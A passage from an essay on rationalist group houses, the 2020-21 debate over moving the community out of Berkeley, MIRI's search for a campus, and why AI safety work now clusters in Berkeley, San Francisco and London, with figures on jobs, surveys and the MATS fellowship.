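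sapphire admitted to having been combative in many of these quarrels. Yet in New York the same person had shared a flat of four for about two years, hosted the weekly meetup there and had a reputation as a peacemaker. This suggests that the setting mattered, though sapphire is hardly a neutral judge, and the pandemic had arrived in the meantime.

The replies were mixed. Another former resident of Decision Tree called it awful, but had lived in quite a few other rationalist houses in New York and the Bay Area and enjoyed them all. Someone who had stayed for a month remembered nothing worse than an unresolved argument about who owned something in the fridge. Someone who had lived in one house for nearly ten years, with good and bad sets of housemates, found the post a bit offensive and not very informative. Several thought the pandemic explained much of the conflict. One, who had spent almost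 a year shut in with eight other people, said very few houses in Berkeley had got through lockdown without bad feelings or someone leaving, though another was extremely glad not to have been alone.

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these accounts. *Location Discussion Takeaways* estimated that there were 38 group houses at one point before the pandemic, but there is no count of the people who lived in such houses over the years, and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. There seems to be no study comparing these houses with other shared housing. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, but were dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Most of the houses left no public record of abuse, and many residents credited theirs with friendship, practical help and a more stable life.

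### Making it easier to leave

Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends who aren't rationalists. An outside job probably helps most, because it pays for everything else. The Bay Area had plenty of these jobs for programmers, but people whose visas tied them to their employer, or who lacked skills that technology companies wanted, had much less protection.

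Some effective altruists have considered discouraging colleagues from living together. A commenter on *An incomplete list of things I think EAs probably shouldn't* guessed that a universal ban would cost thousands of dollars a month in extra rent and office space, and would make people lonelier. But most of the saving on rent comes from having housemates, who needn't be colleagues. The area had dozens of rationalist houses, so the staff of a small organisation could have lived in several different ones and still had friends at home.

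It also helps if tenants have their own agreement with a landlord who isn't their employer, so that they don't lose their home when they resign. Cheap rent can also make it hard for people to leave, as it did at Decision Tree. A commenter on sapphire's post suggested deciding in advance how bad things would have to get before leaving, and keeping notes, since people's memories of last week are unreliable. Another house gave newcomers a two-month trial and then voted on them. This protects existing residents but may alarm a newcomer who has given up a flat in another city.

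Independent complaint channels are harder to arrange. One commenter had lived in a university fraternity where members could complain anonymously and people uninvolved in the dispute would decide on mediation, extra chores or a fine. The commenter conceded that a house of eight might be too small for this. Several houses could have shared a panel for quarrels about noise and washing-up. For an accusation of assault, even the whole community was too small, because almost any panel would have included a friend, former partner or possible employer of someone involved. Such cases needed an outside professional or the police, and an employer or household willing to act on what they found.

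## Why the community did not move away in 2020 and 2021

The pandemic removed many of the practical reasons for living in Berkeley. By September 2020, work and university courses had gone online, tenants could get out of expensive leases, and people couldn't see the friends they had moved to be near. Most of the rationalist houses mingyuan knew had moved or dissolved. Many who remained hoped their friends would come back, or didn't know where else to go.

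That month mingyuan asked LessWrong readers whether the community should settle somewhere else. People had been complaining about Berkeley since the first rationalists arrived, and readers now listed high rents, wildfires, power cuts, taxes, crime and a political climate in which some felt they had to keep quiet. But someone who had lived in north Oakland for six years found the East Bay very pleasant, and had paid more than $1,000 a month in rent in only one of those years.

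mingyuan had always dismissed suggestions of other cities, because it seemed too hard to get several hundred people to give up their jobs, homes and friends at the same time. Now many of them had already left and would have to choose somewhere to live anyway.

### The difficulty of moving together

Suppose ten friends live in Berkeley. Each gets one point for each of the others in the same city, and would get two more for living somewhere cheaper and quieter, after subtracting the cost of moving. If they all stay, each has nine points. If they all move, each has eleven, but anyone who moves alone has only two.

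Someone who expects k of the other nine to move gets k + 2 points by moving and 9 − k by staying. Moving is better only if at least four others move. So all ten could prefer the new city and still stay in Berkeley, without any of them making a mistake.

It gets harder if they disagree about where to go. If five move to Boston and five to Austin, each has four friends nearby plus the two extra points, for a total of six, which is worse than the nine they started with.

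LessWrong readers recommended many places, including Berlin, Bucharest, Madison in Wisconsin, and Oulu in Finland, which is near the Arctic Circle. One reader was collecting names for a new community in a Wyoming county of about 2,000 people, where 2,200 acres were for sale for $1 million. Another saw little point in making a proposal because they had seen so many others come to nothing.

Some people left on their own. One independent researcher moved to Las Vegas and got a flat with 50% more space for about half the rent, so savings that would have run short within a year would last longer. Two AI safety researchers who shared a house in Reno, Nevada, offered their spare room for $400 a month, less than half the price of a room in a Berkeley group house. In September 2021 it was still empty, though they said they hadn't tried very hard to fill it.

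### A spreadsheet with 1,500 cells

In November 2020 mingyuan published *Location Discussion Takeaways*, along with a spreadsheet that compared the suggested places. Many of its nearly 1,500 cells were empty because mingyuan had been filling it in alone. Readers could add to it, but more data wouldn't have settled where to move, because some people wanted low costs, others wanted high salaries, and few places offer both. People also disagreed about whether wildfires or winter would be worse to live with.

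mingyuan therefore concentrated on two things that almost everyone needed, a thriving community in person and a sense of safety. Several readers wanted to leave the United States, or at least its cities, because they feared political violence. mingyuan thought this very unlikely, and pointed out that people in rural areas often had strong political views and guns. Anyone with a car and a passport could probably get out in time if things became worse.

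Finding a place that suited the community was harder. It had to be easy for others to move to, with jobs for perhaps 200 extra people, a reasonable chance of finding someone to date, and an international airport within about two hours' drive. Visa requirements made most foreign cities less suitable. When mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could name only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire.

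This was a guess about other people's plans, and nobody seems to have asked them. It also has little bearing on Boston or Austin, which have many more jobs. But in a decision like this, guesses matter almost as much as real preferences. In the example of the ten friends, somebody who would move with four others will stay if they expect only three to go.

mingyuan concluded that both the community and MIRI should stay in the Bay Area. If California became impossible, perhaps because of longer fire seasons or laws hostile to technology companies, the next choice was Boston, which had MIT and plenty of programming jobs. If they had to leave the country, it was Oxford, where people had worked on catastrophic risks for many years. mingyuan disliked living in the Bay Area more than most rationalists there did, and would have moved everyone to Oxford by magic if that had been possible. That makes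 the recommendation to stay more convincing.

Some people also considered shorter moves within the Bay Area. mingyuan thought a large group could go to the South Bay without much disruption, and that researchers who wanted quiet could live in a suburb such as Moraga, east of Berkeley. Oliver Habryka and some friends drove out to look at it. According to someone who heard about the trip, the houses had only about two bedrooms each and were roughly five times as far apart as in Berkeley. There were no pavements and no obvious place to meet, so people would hardly have seen each other without cars and constant effort.

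### Scott Alexander's assurance contract

Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, thought the Bay Area was in many ways a terrible place to live, but the best place to recruit people. He argued that a programmer would more readily move there than to Phoenix for a job at MIRI, and that an occasional reader of LessWrong was more likely to live there already. If people wanted to leave anyway, he suggested consulting the main organisations, voting on a destination and then using an assurance contract, which binds the people who sign it only once enough others have signed. He guessed that 50 signatures might be enough, but said he was probably too attached to his own group house to take part.

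Such a contract removes the risk of moving alone. If it takes effect only when all ten friends have signed, nobody can end up with two points. A lower threshold is easier to reach but riskier. If five sign and move, each of them has six points until the others follow. The others have a good reason to follow, because each can get seven points by moving and only four by staying, but the first five have to trust them to do it. Fifty people would have been about an eighth of the Bay Area community, so the contract would have suited a group of close friends much better than fifty people from across the community.

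Alexander's precedent was the Free State Project, a plan for 20,000 libertarians to move to one small state so they could influence its politics. Jason Sorens, then a doctoral student at Yale, proposed it in 2001. Participants declared their "solemn intent" to move within five years of the 20,000th signature. They chose New Hampshire in 2003, when they had about 5,000 signatures, and reached 20,000 in 2016. The libertarian magazine Reason called the conditional pledge an interesting way to solve the "no, you go first" problem and said it had worked.

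Most of the 20,000 did not go on to move, although Alexander believed they had. The totals are confusing because the Free State Project also welcomes people who already live in New Hampshire. Kitch (2021), in *When it began, ‘I had no idea what it would look like’*, gives the project's 2016 count of arrivals as 5,223, but Sorens spoke that year of roughly 2,000 migrants and 3,000 existing residents, which would mean that only a tenth of the target had come. In 2018 NHPR's *You Asked, We Answered* put the number of Free Staters in the state at about 4,300, as many as 3,000 of whom had reportedly already lived there.

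The deadline passed early in 2021. Kitch reported that autumn that there was no precise tally, but that the number of migrants had fallen short. Later estimates are higher. The project's director told InDepthNH (2025) that between 3,000 and 7,000 current residents had moved there for the project. In March 2026 the organisation told the Concord Monitor that 6,000 to 10,000 people had moved over 25 years, which may include people who have since left. Even by the highest figure, at most half of the signatories moved, since some of these people may never have signed the pledge.

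If rationalists had kept their promises at the rate the 2025 estimate implies, 50 signatures would have produced between 8 and 18 residents. They might have done better, because it is harder to break a promise to friends than to strangers. They could also have asked for a deposit, whereas the libertarians faced no penalty for not moving. About 1,900 libertarians had moved before the 20,000th signature obliged them to, so some of the project's most useful recruits didn't need the contract.

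### MIRI's search for a campus

MIRI was looking for a new location at the same time. In the autumn of 2020 its main options were the area around Toronto and rural New Hampshire, within a couple of hours' drive of Boston. By May 2021 it expected to move "with high probability" and hoped to choose a place within six weeks. MIRI's communications lead explained what it wanted and asked readers for advice in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*.

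MIRI's priority was a place where researchers could think unusually clearly. It wanted at least 20 acres, and ideally more than 50, with buildings it could use soon and permission to build more. The land had to be quiet and close to nature, but near enough to a town for restaurants and taxis. After hundreds of hours of searching, MIRI had listed 30 promising areas but had found a suitable property in only two.

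One site was near Bellingham, a city of 90,000 people in Washington state, between Seattle and Vancouver. Homes there cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. The city had good food and forests, but it was often cloudy and had few jobs apart from service work. The other site was near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, a little over an hour by train from New York City. MIRI liked the idea of being near New York, and imagined a chain of rationalist communities along the railway line. But the area had ticks that carry Lyme disease, and the communications lead had a long list of questions about them.

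The communications lead estimated about a 50% chance of moving to one of these two areas or somewhere similar, and a 50% chance of moving to an ordinary office in a city such as Reno, which, taken literally, left no chance of staying in Berkeley.

Readers pointed out problems with both places. Someone from Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, thought they were too far from big cities for MIRI to hire good people, especially those whose partners also needed jobs. People who had lived around New York warned that an hour's train ride to Grand Central usually meant an hour and a half or more from door to door. One person who expected to move with MIRI suffered badly from the lack of light in winter, and saw a 40% chance of giving up within a year or two if MIRI chose the Seattle area. This person had kept quiet until then to avoid complicating the decision.

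A remote campus would also have made it harder to leave MIRI. In the Bay Area, as Adam Scholl had pointed out, people could change employer and keep their friends. But New York, Boston and Seattle have plenty of jobs too, so his argument is much stronger against a remote campus than for Berkeley. One commenter thought Berkeley was worse than most places in this respect, because its politics were so far to the left that the commenter felt able to speak freely only among rationalists and so had nowhere else to socialise. Another resident had felt less trapped, having found good company at the university and among start-up founders and programmers.

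A third possibility, a campus on the rural edge of the Bay Area, got less attention. It would have given MIRI the peace and quiet it wanted, and people could have visited without moving across the country. One reader had seen plots of 16 to 30 acres for about $1 million in Orinda, just over the hills from Berkeley.

On 28 June Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, announced that MIRI would stay unless a new reason to move came up. This was mainly because MIRI had become less sure of its research strategy. It didn't want to make a costly move based on a prediction of what MIRI would look like in two or five years. It also planned to let more staff live and work elsewhere. Bellingham now seemed too isolated and too dark in winter. MIRI was still investigating the risk of Lyme disease around Peekskill when it stopped looking.

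Borgeson's announcement gives mingyuan's argument only limited support. He expressed a similar worry about isolation, but he didn't say that Berkeley was a good place for MIRI or that leaving would break up the community. MIRI could stay without agreeing on anything, but to leave it had to find a site that still seemed suitable after months of scrutiny. Shortly before the decision, one reader had asked MIRI to announce something that week because people were already choosing where to live next.

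### One hub or several

Habryka suspected that the rationalist community basically wouldn't exist without its hub in Berkeley. If he was right, a failed move could have ended the community. mingyuan wasn't sure, and thought that without one dominant city, local groups might have mattered more, as New York's did in its early days.

Vaniver, who helped Habryka revive LessWrong, also had doubts. He thought that if MIRI had always been in Oxford, there would still have been communities in the Bay Area, New York, Boston and Seattle, and perhaps healthier ones. He had laid the groundwork for the new LessWrong while living in Austin, and had met people by flying to CFAR reunions and winter solstices. He suspected that living far away had kept him interested in the site, because people in Berkeley could go to events instead. He moved to Berkeley in October 2016 to work for MIRI, and remembered Habryka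 committing to the project at a party around New Year. Living in the same city made the work much easier, but Vaniver couldn't say whether video calls would have been enough.

Vaniver's account weakens one of the best arguments for a single hub, since the friendship that produced LessWrong 2.0 owed something to air travel as well as to Berkeley. It doesn't refute Habryka, because Bay Area organisations had helped to create the events Vaniver flew to.

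Vaniver thought organisations got more done when they were close together, but that a movement recruited better with a healthy group near every major university. A contributor to *One hub or many*, a LessWrong discussion from the same period, made a similar distinction and concluded that people should stop encouraging others to move to Berkeley. The contributor had long avoided the community, partly because its blogs were full of references to personal dramas in Berkeley. The people at a local meetup turned out to be friendlier and more normal than expected, and the contributor ended up running a group.

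Having only one hub was also risky, because bad habits of thought or behaviour that took hold there could spread to almost everyone. But several hubs might each have been too small. New York had long been a second hub, and one commenter thought that relations between the groups had never worked well and that there might not be enough committed people for two hubs.

One participant argued that Berkeley differed from the many other cities with meetups because it had jobs at organisations connected to the community. People energetic enough to run a group elsewhere often wanted such a job. If the participant is right, a second hub would need employers as well as organisers. Berlin may be a partial exception. A member of the group there could think of only one person who had left for the Bay Area, to work at OpenAI, but several who had moved to Berlin because of its rationalists.

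mingyuan also wanted the community to pay more attention to smaller hubs, but had no concrete plan. Prague was a promising example. CFAR had been running several workshops a year there and training Czech instructors, and citizens of other EU countries could move there far more easily than to California.

Effective altruists had a similar argument about the Bay Area. In *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, one of them preferred Boston because it had less of a status hierarchy, whereas in the Bay Area access to the best workspaces clearly showed who belonged to the elite. But this person suspected that Boston was more relaxed only because it was smaller, and expected a similar hierarchy to form there if it became as popular as Berkeley.

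## How much of today's AI safety geography comes from this migration

### Where people work on AI safety

Most people in AI safety work in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford or Washington, according to the LessWrong post *There should be more AI safety hubs*. It also mentions smaller groups in Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. This is one person's impression, but it is hard to improve on because nobody seems to have published a count of the field's staff by city.

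Even the total size of the AI safety field is hard to work out. In the spring of 2026, a contractor for MATS, the training programme that used to meet at the Lightcone Offices, spent several weeks trying to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor recalls that the same people held senior positions at several organisations, and that some groups also worked on other risks, so the contractor had to decide how much of each to count. MATS planned to publish the results later that year.

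*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers and gives numbers for each organisation. METR, which tests what AI models can do, had 31 people and FAR AI had 15, both in Berkeley. In London, Apollo Research had 19 and Conjecture had 10. Three university research groups in the Boston area had a total of 22. These are only a few of the organisations, and counts like this miss many academics who study safety in ordinary university departments.

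Surveys of effective altruists give percentages by city, though many effective altruists don't work on AI. The table combines Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Geographic Distribution of EAs* and *EAS2020 Geography* with Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*.

| Share of respondents living in | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 9% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| London | 7% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
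| New York | 5% | 4.9% | 3.3% |

Washington had 3.8% in 2024. Elsey and Moss warn against treating such changes as growth or decline, because a keen local organiser can get many more members to fill in the survey. In the 2024 survey, London had half of the British respondents, while the Bay Area had only a sixth of the American ones. The figures combine Berkeley and San Francisco into a single Bay Area total.

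The Bay Area was much further ahead in a count of job adverts. A commenter on *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF* looked at 112 AI safety and policy roles on the job board of 80,000 Hours, the careers charity. San Francisco, which may have included Berkeley, had 61 (54%), London had 16 (14%), and the other 35 were elsewhere or remote. The comment is undated, but it mentions FAR AI, so it can't be older than 2022.

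London has probably gained since then. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers adverts on the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, posted 215 of them, Anthropic posted 253, and 53 non-profits posted a total of 440. The analysis doesn't break the adverts down by city, and a growing organisation advertises more jobs than a stable one of the same size.

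### Berkeley and San Francisco

Most of the Bay Area's independent research groups are in Berkeley, while the best-known AI companies are in San Francisco. Berkeley has MIRI, Redwood Research, FAR AI, METR and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that works mainly on theory. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which is part of the University of California, is also there. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, as does Coefficient Giving, the large grant-maker that used to be called Open Philanthropy.

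*Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, recommends seven institutes. At least four of them are in Berkeley: ARC, CHAI, FAR AI and the shared workspace Constellation.

The two kinds of employer also look for different skills. Nearly half of the AI companies' adverts on the 80,000 Hours board listed information security skills, and 37% listed research skills. The non-profits' adverts most often listed research skills, at 47%, followed by policy and outreach.

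The division between San Francisco and Berkeley isn't strict. In 2022 some of Open Philanthropy's staff worked at Constellation in Berkeley, across the bay from their own office in San Francisco. OpenAI's outside safety fellows can also work at Constellation, or remotely, according to AI Safety Tracker's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026*. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and it presumably offers fellows space in Berkeley because it thinks they will benefit from the other researchers there.

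A research group that mainly wanted to be near the AI companies and its largest funder could have rented an office in San Francisco. The only reasons to choose Berkeley in particular were the university, the earlier settlement around MIRI and CFAR, and perhaps cheaper offices.

### The settlement around MIRI and CFAR

The earlier migration explains well why MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone are in the Bay Area. MIRI's announcements from 2005 and 2013 and Oliver Habryka's account of the new LessWrong support this.

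Today's AI companies can't have drawn the first settlers, because the institute was in Berkeley by 2011 and OpenAI began at the end of 2015. The older technology industry did help, mostly by providing donors and jobs.

The locations of organisations founded after 2020 are much harder to explain. By then a founder could have come to Berkeley for colleagues, the university, money or the companies across the bay, and many had ties to all of them. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC in 2021, had done research with the institute in Berkeley in 2012, taken a doctorate at the university and worked at OpenAI. Attributing ARC's location to only one of these ties would be a guess.

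Effective altruists often attribute the Bay Area's importance to founder effects, meaning that it became a hub because the first organisations happened to start there. One of them pointed out that only CFAR, of the early organisations, had started there, and suggested the term "funders' effects" instead, since GiveWell and the Singularity Institute had moved there to be closer to their donors.

### The AI companies and the university

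San Francisco has AI safety teams because OpenAI and Anthropic are there. OpenAI's founders already had strong ties to the local technology industry, and former OpenAI employees started Anthropic. Both companies would very probably have opened there even if the Singularity Institute had stayed in Atlanta, though this is also a guess. Habryka believes that the community helped to found these companies, but that concerns whether they would exist and has little bearing on where they would be.

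The companies also attract other organisations. According to *Announcing our San Francisco office*, the UK AI Security Institute opened its office there to hire more top talent, work closely with its American counterpart and engage more with the wider AI research community. None of these aims depends on a rationalist community nearby.

CHAI is in Berkeley because of the University of California. Its founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had taught there since the 1980s, so MIRI didn't bring him to Berkeley. A researcher who received funding from CHAI defended its location in an online discussion. The researcher agreed that an organisation could do great work elsewhere, but saw a significant advantage in being in or near a major centre of AI research, and named London and Montreal as other strong ones. The researcher also objected to the assumption that everyone at an alignment organisation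 belongs to the rationalist or effective altruist communities.

The university also trained people who went on to work elsewhere in the field. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR AI, earned his doctorate there, and Habryka was a student there before he ran Lightcone.

But a good university isn't enough to explain the cluster in Berkeley. Stanford, across the bay, is at least as strong in AI and hosted the first Singularity Summit, but it has no comparable group of independent safety organisations around it. MATS began under the name of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university programme, but its fellows worked in Berkeley, where the Lightcone Offices had desks for them. MATS is also separate from the University of California, and its *Summer 2025* says that participants won't get student cards. If being near a university had been the main consideration, Palo Alto would have been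 the obvious place for MATS. This is some of the better evidence that the earlier settlement still mattered in the 2020s.

### GiveWell's move and the money that followed

GiveWell decided in 2012 to move from New York to San Francisco, mainly so that it could meet in person with the founders of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. GiveWell had first made contact with the foundation in 2011, when Good Ventures gave $750,000 to charities that GiveWell recommended. In 2012 it gave $2 million to such charities, and GiveWell played a significant part in another $1.1 million of its grants to other organisations.

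GiveWell also wanted to find out whether it could reach more large donors in San Francisco than in New York, as several supporters had suggested.

AI safety doesn't seem to have been a reason for GiveWell's move to the Bay Area. In the month GiveWell completed the move, Karnofsky (2013) wrote in *GiveWell's Plan for 2013* that "probably the single biggest open question" was how far to broaden GiveWell's research beyond its traditional kind of charity. GiveWell Labs, the branch that did this broader research, became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving. So the people who would run the field's largest funder came to the Bay Area before they had decided how much to work on new causes.

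Once GiveWell's staff were in the Bay Area, they could easily meet the people who had moved there for the institute. This may have changed how they thought about AI, but we can't tell from GiveWell's announcements at the time.

Funding is a better explanation for why some organisations exist than for where they are. Thiel backed DeepMind in London and Jaan Tallinn backed Lightcone from Estonia, so neither needed to be near the recipient. A nearby funder may matter most to small groups, which have no track record and benefit more from being known personally.

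The funders and the technology industry also overlap as causes, because Thiel and Moskovitz both made much of their money from Facebook. If Facebook had stayed in Massachusetts, GiveWell might have moved there from New York instead of to San Francisco.

### London and Oxford

London and Oxford show that AI safety can concentrate somewhere without a migration like the one to Berkeley. In Oxford it grew up around philosophers and students who were already at the university. The philosophers included Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, and some of the students started 80,000 Hours. Its first office was a balcony above a college dining hall, and it later moved to a tiny room behind an estate agent's, as 80,000 Hours recalled in an interview.

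The first large employer in London was DeepMind, founded there in 2010. In 2023 the government set up a taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. According to CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, the taskforce received £100 million and was meant to work like a "startup within government". The money paid for salaries that no group house could have offered. It was roughly seventy times the annual cost of running the Lightcone Offices, without converting pounds into dollars.

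London also has a shared workspace for safety researchers, called LISA, and a fellowship at GovAI, a research group that grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute. AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026* lists £12,000 for three months, plus help with travel and a visa.

However, London is imperfect evidence of what would have happened without Berkeley, because the two places have exchanged people and money from the start. DeepMind's founders, for example, met Thiel through the Singularity Summit. MATS lists Apollo Research among the organisations its former fellows helped found, so a Berkeley programme contributed to at least one of London's independent groups.

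The comparison still limits how much the migration can explain. Without the migration, DeepMind would probably have found other investors, and a British government that wanted to understand AI would probably still have hired people in London. If so, the Bay Area would also have a lot of safety work by now, because it had more AI companies than London. That work might be mostly inside those companies and the universities, with fewer small non-profits and no particular reason to be in Berkeley.

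80,000 Hours moved to the Bay Area in 2016 and 2017 and back to Britain in 2019, even though donors and most of the AI companies were in the Bay Area. Its return is weaker evidence about research groups, whose staff may need to see each other's work every week, because 80,000 Hours mainly published career advice and talked to people in many countries. In 2026 it advertised for an adviser who could work in London, Washington, San Francisco or at home.

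### From Benton Street to MATS

New researchers now often come to Berkeley through MATS, which works much like the Singularity Institute's house in Santa Clara did. It brings people to the area for a few months and gives them somewhere to live and something to work on, and many then find jobs in the field. MATS has far more money and people, with 98 fellows and 57 mentors in the summer of 2025, compared with the house's 15 residents in the summer of 2009.

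| | The institute's house, 2009–10 | MATS, summer 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | three weeks to three months | 1 June to 20 August |
| Pay | none for a first stay | $19,200 |
| Computing budget | none | $24,000 |
| Room and food | free | free |
| Travel | flight paid if necessary | paid |
| First step | an email about oneself | a general application |

The pay in MATS's figures for 2027 works out to $6,400 a month, the same as it offers for the winter before and up from $5,000 in the autumn of 2026. That pay alone is more than six times what Salamon estimated a volunteer would cost per month in total. The programmer with a mortgage who hesitated over Salamon's call might well have been able to accept the MATS terms.

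Getting in is harder. One applicant reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) that the MATS application took 22 hours. The general form took four hours, questions for particular mentors took 13, and a coding test and a work test took the rest. MATS also asked for two references. The applicant estimated the acceptance rate at around 5 to 8% and didn't get a place. Salamon had worried about losing good people who were too timid to send an email, and a process like this must put off many more of them. But she could be welcoming because she wasn't paying anyone.

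MATS also arranges J-1 visas, which let foreigners come to the United States for training and research. This removes one of the worst obstacles for people from abroad. According to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, those who can't get an American visa may be able to work from the MATS office in London, but MATS doesn't help with British visas, so anyone who needs one has to arrange it themselves.

Most fellows have chosen Berkeley over London. MATS prefers them to attend in person because it considers daily contact with other fellows and local researchers a core part of the programme. After the programme, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got it. They can spend the extension in Berkeley, in London or working remotely. MATS doesn't seem to publish how many fellows settle in the Bay Area.

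By early 2026, 446 people had been MATS fellows over four years. MATS reported that about 80% of them worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field. The 80% is roughly 360 people, or about a third of the estimated 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. The two figures count slightly different things, since some fellows may do security jobs that the 1,100 leaves out. Many would also have entered the field without MATS, which rejects more than nine in ten applicants and mostly admits people who were already promising. Still, a large share of the field has passed through this one programme. MATS added its first autumn cohort in 2026, bringing the total to three a year.

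This is only partly due to the earlier migration. Lightcone helped to house the programme, but the mentors now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as from Berkeley's non-profits. The companies would attract researchers to the region without the rationalists' help. The newcomers can also meet people in Berkeley who moved there for MIRI fifteen years ago.

### The case for other cities

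Around 2022 an effective altruist argued that the American movement should centre on the East Coast. Nobody had chosen the Bay Area for the movement's sake, and the stretch from Boston to Washington was closer to Europe and had far more top universities to recruit from. People working on engineered diseases already had good reasons to be in Boston or Baltimore, as did people working on policy to be in Washington. The writer also thought the move would save money and make the movement look less like an offshoot of Silicon Valley, but conceded that people working on AI safety might be best placed where they were.

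Many readers disagreed. One thought that students could learn about effective altruism anywhere, and that where they learned about it had little effect on where they lived once they had careers. The same reader pointed out that rents in New York and Washington were also high, so anyone who took the savings seriously ought to recommend the countryside. Another objected that Boston, New York and Washington couldn't count as one hub, because a hub is a place where any two people could easily meet every week. San Francisco and Berkeley meet that definition, as do London and Oxford.

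Several readers thought AI was a decisive reason to be in the Bay Area. One, who grew up in California, was about to leave for Colorado because of the cost of living. That reader still called the case for the Bay Area "totally ironclad" for people who considered AI the greatest danger, because they could influence the leading companies there and recruit their researchers. A reader in Israel replied that DeepMind was mostly in London and that Google and Meta had AI researchers all over the world.

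The strongest reason to stay may be that everyone else is there. One reader agreed that the hubs had arisen by accident but thought this no longer mattered much. A group that started elsewhere would give up being near the other groups and the funders, and moving them all would take weeks or months of each organisation's time. The organisations face the same problem as the ten friends. This would also explain why the original causes are so hard to disentangle, since newcomers who go to Berkeley because others are there don't need to know why the others came.

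Quality of life probably isn't what attracts people to the existing hubs. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* notes that quality-of-life rankings often leave those hubs out of the top ten. Auckland, Vancouver and Vienna rank much higher but have fewer effective altruists.

*There should be more AI safety hubs* more modestly proposes opening shared offices in cities that have many programmers but no centre for safety research, such as Seattle, Austin or Montreal. Students can move to Berkeley fairly easily, but people in mid-career with a house and children often can't, however convinced they are that the work matters, so the field loses experienced people. The post adds that researchers in Britain and the Bay Area already have different priorities and improve each other's work by arguing about them.

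It also gives the arguments against. The few people who could set up such an office well have other valuable things to do. Researchers may gain so much from working close together that a new hub does harm by keeping them away from the old ones. An office is also hard to justify in a city where nobody would use it, though without one there may never be enough people to use it. Berkeley got past this stage because the Singularity Institute rented space for a handful of volunteers and readers were already meeting nearby. One commenter thought that Boston should have had a hub long ago but that Seattle should wait until it had more momentum.
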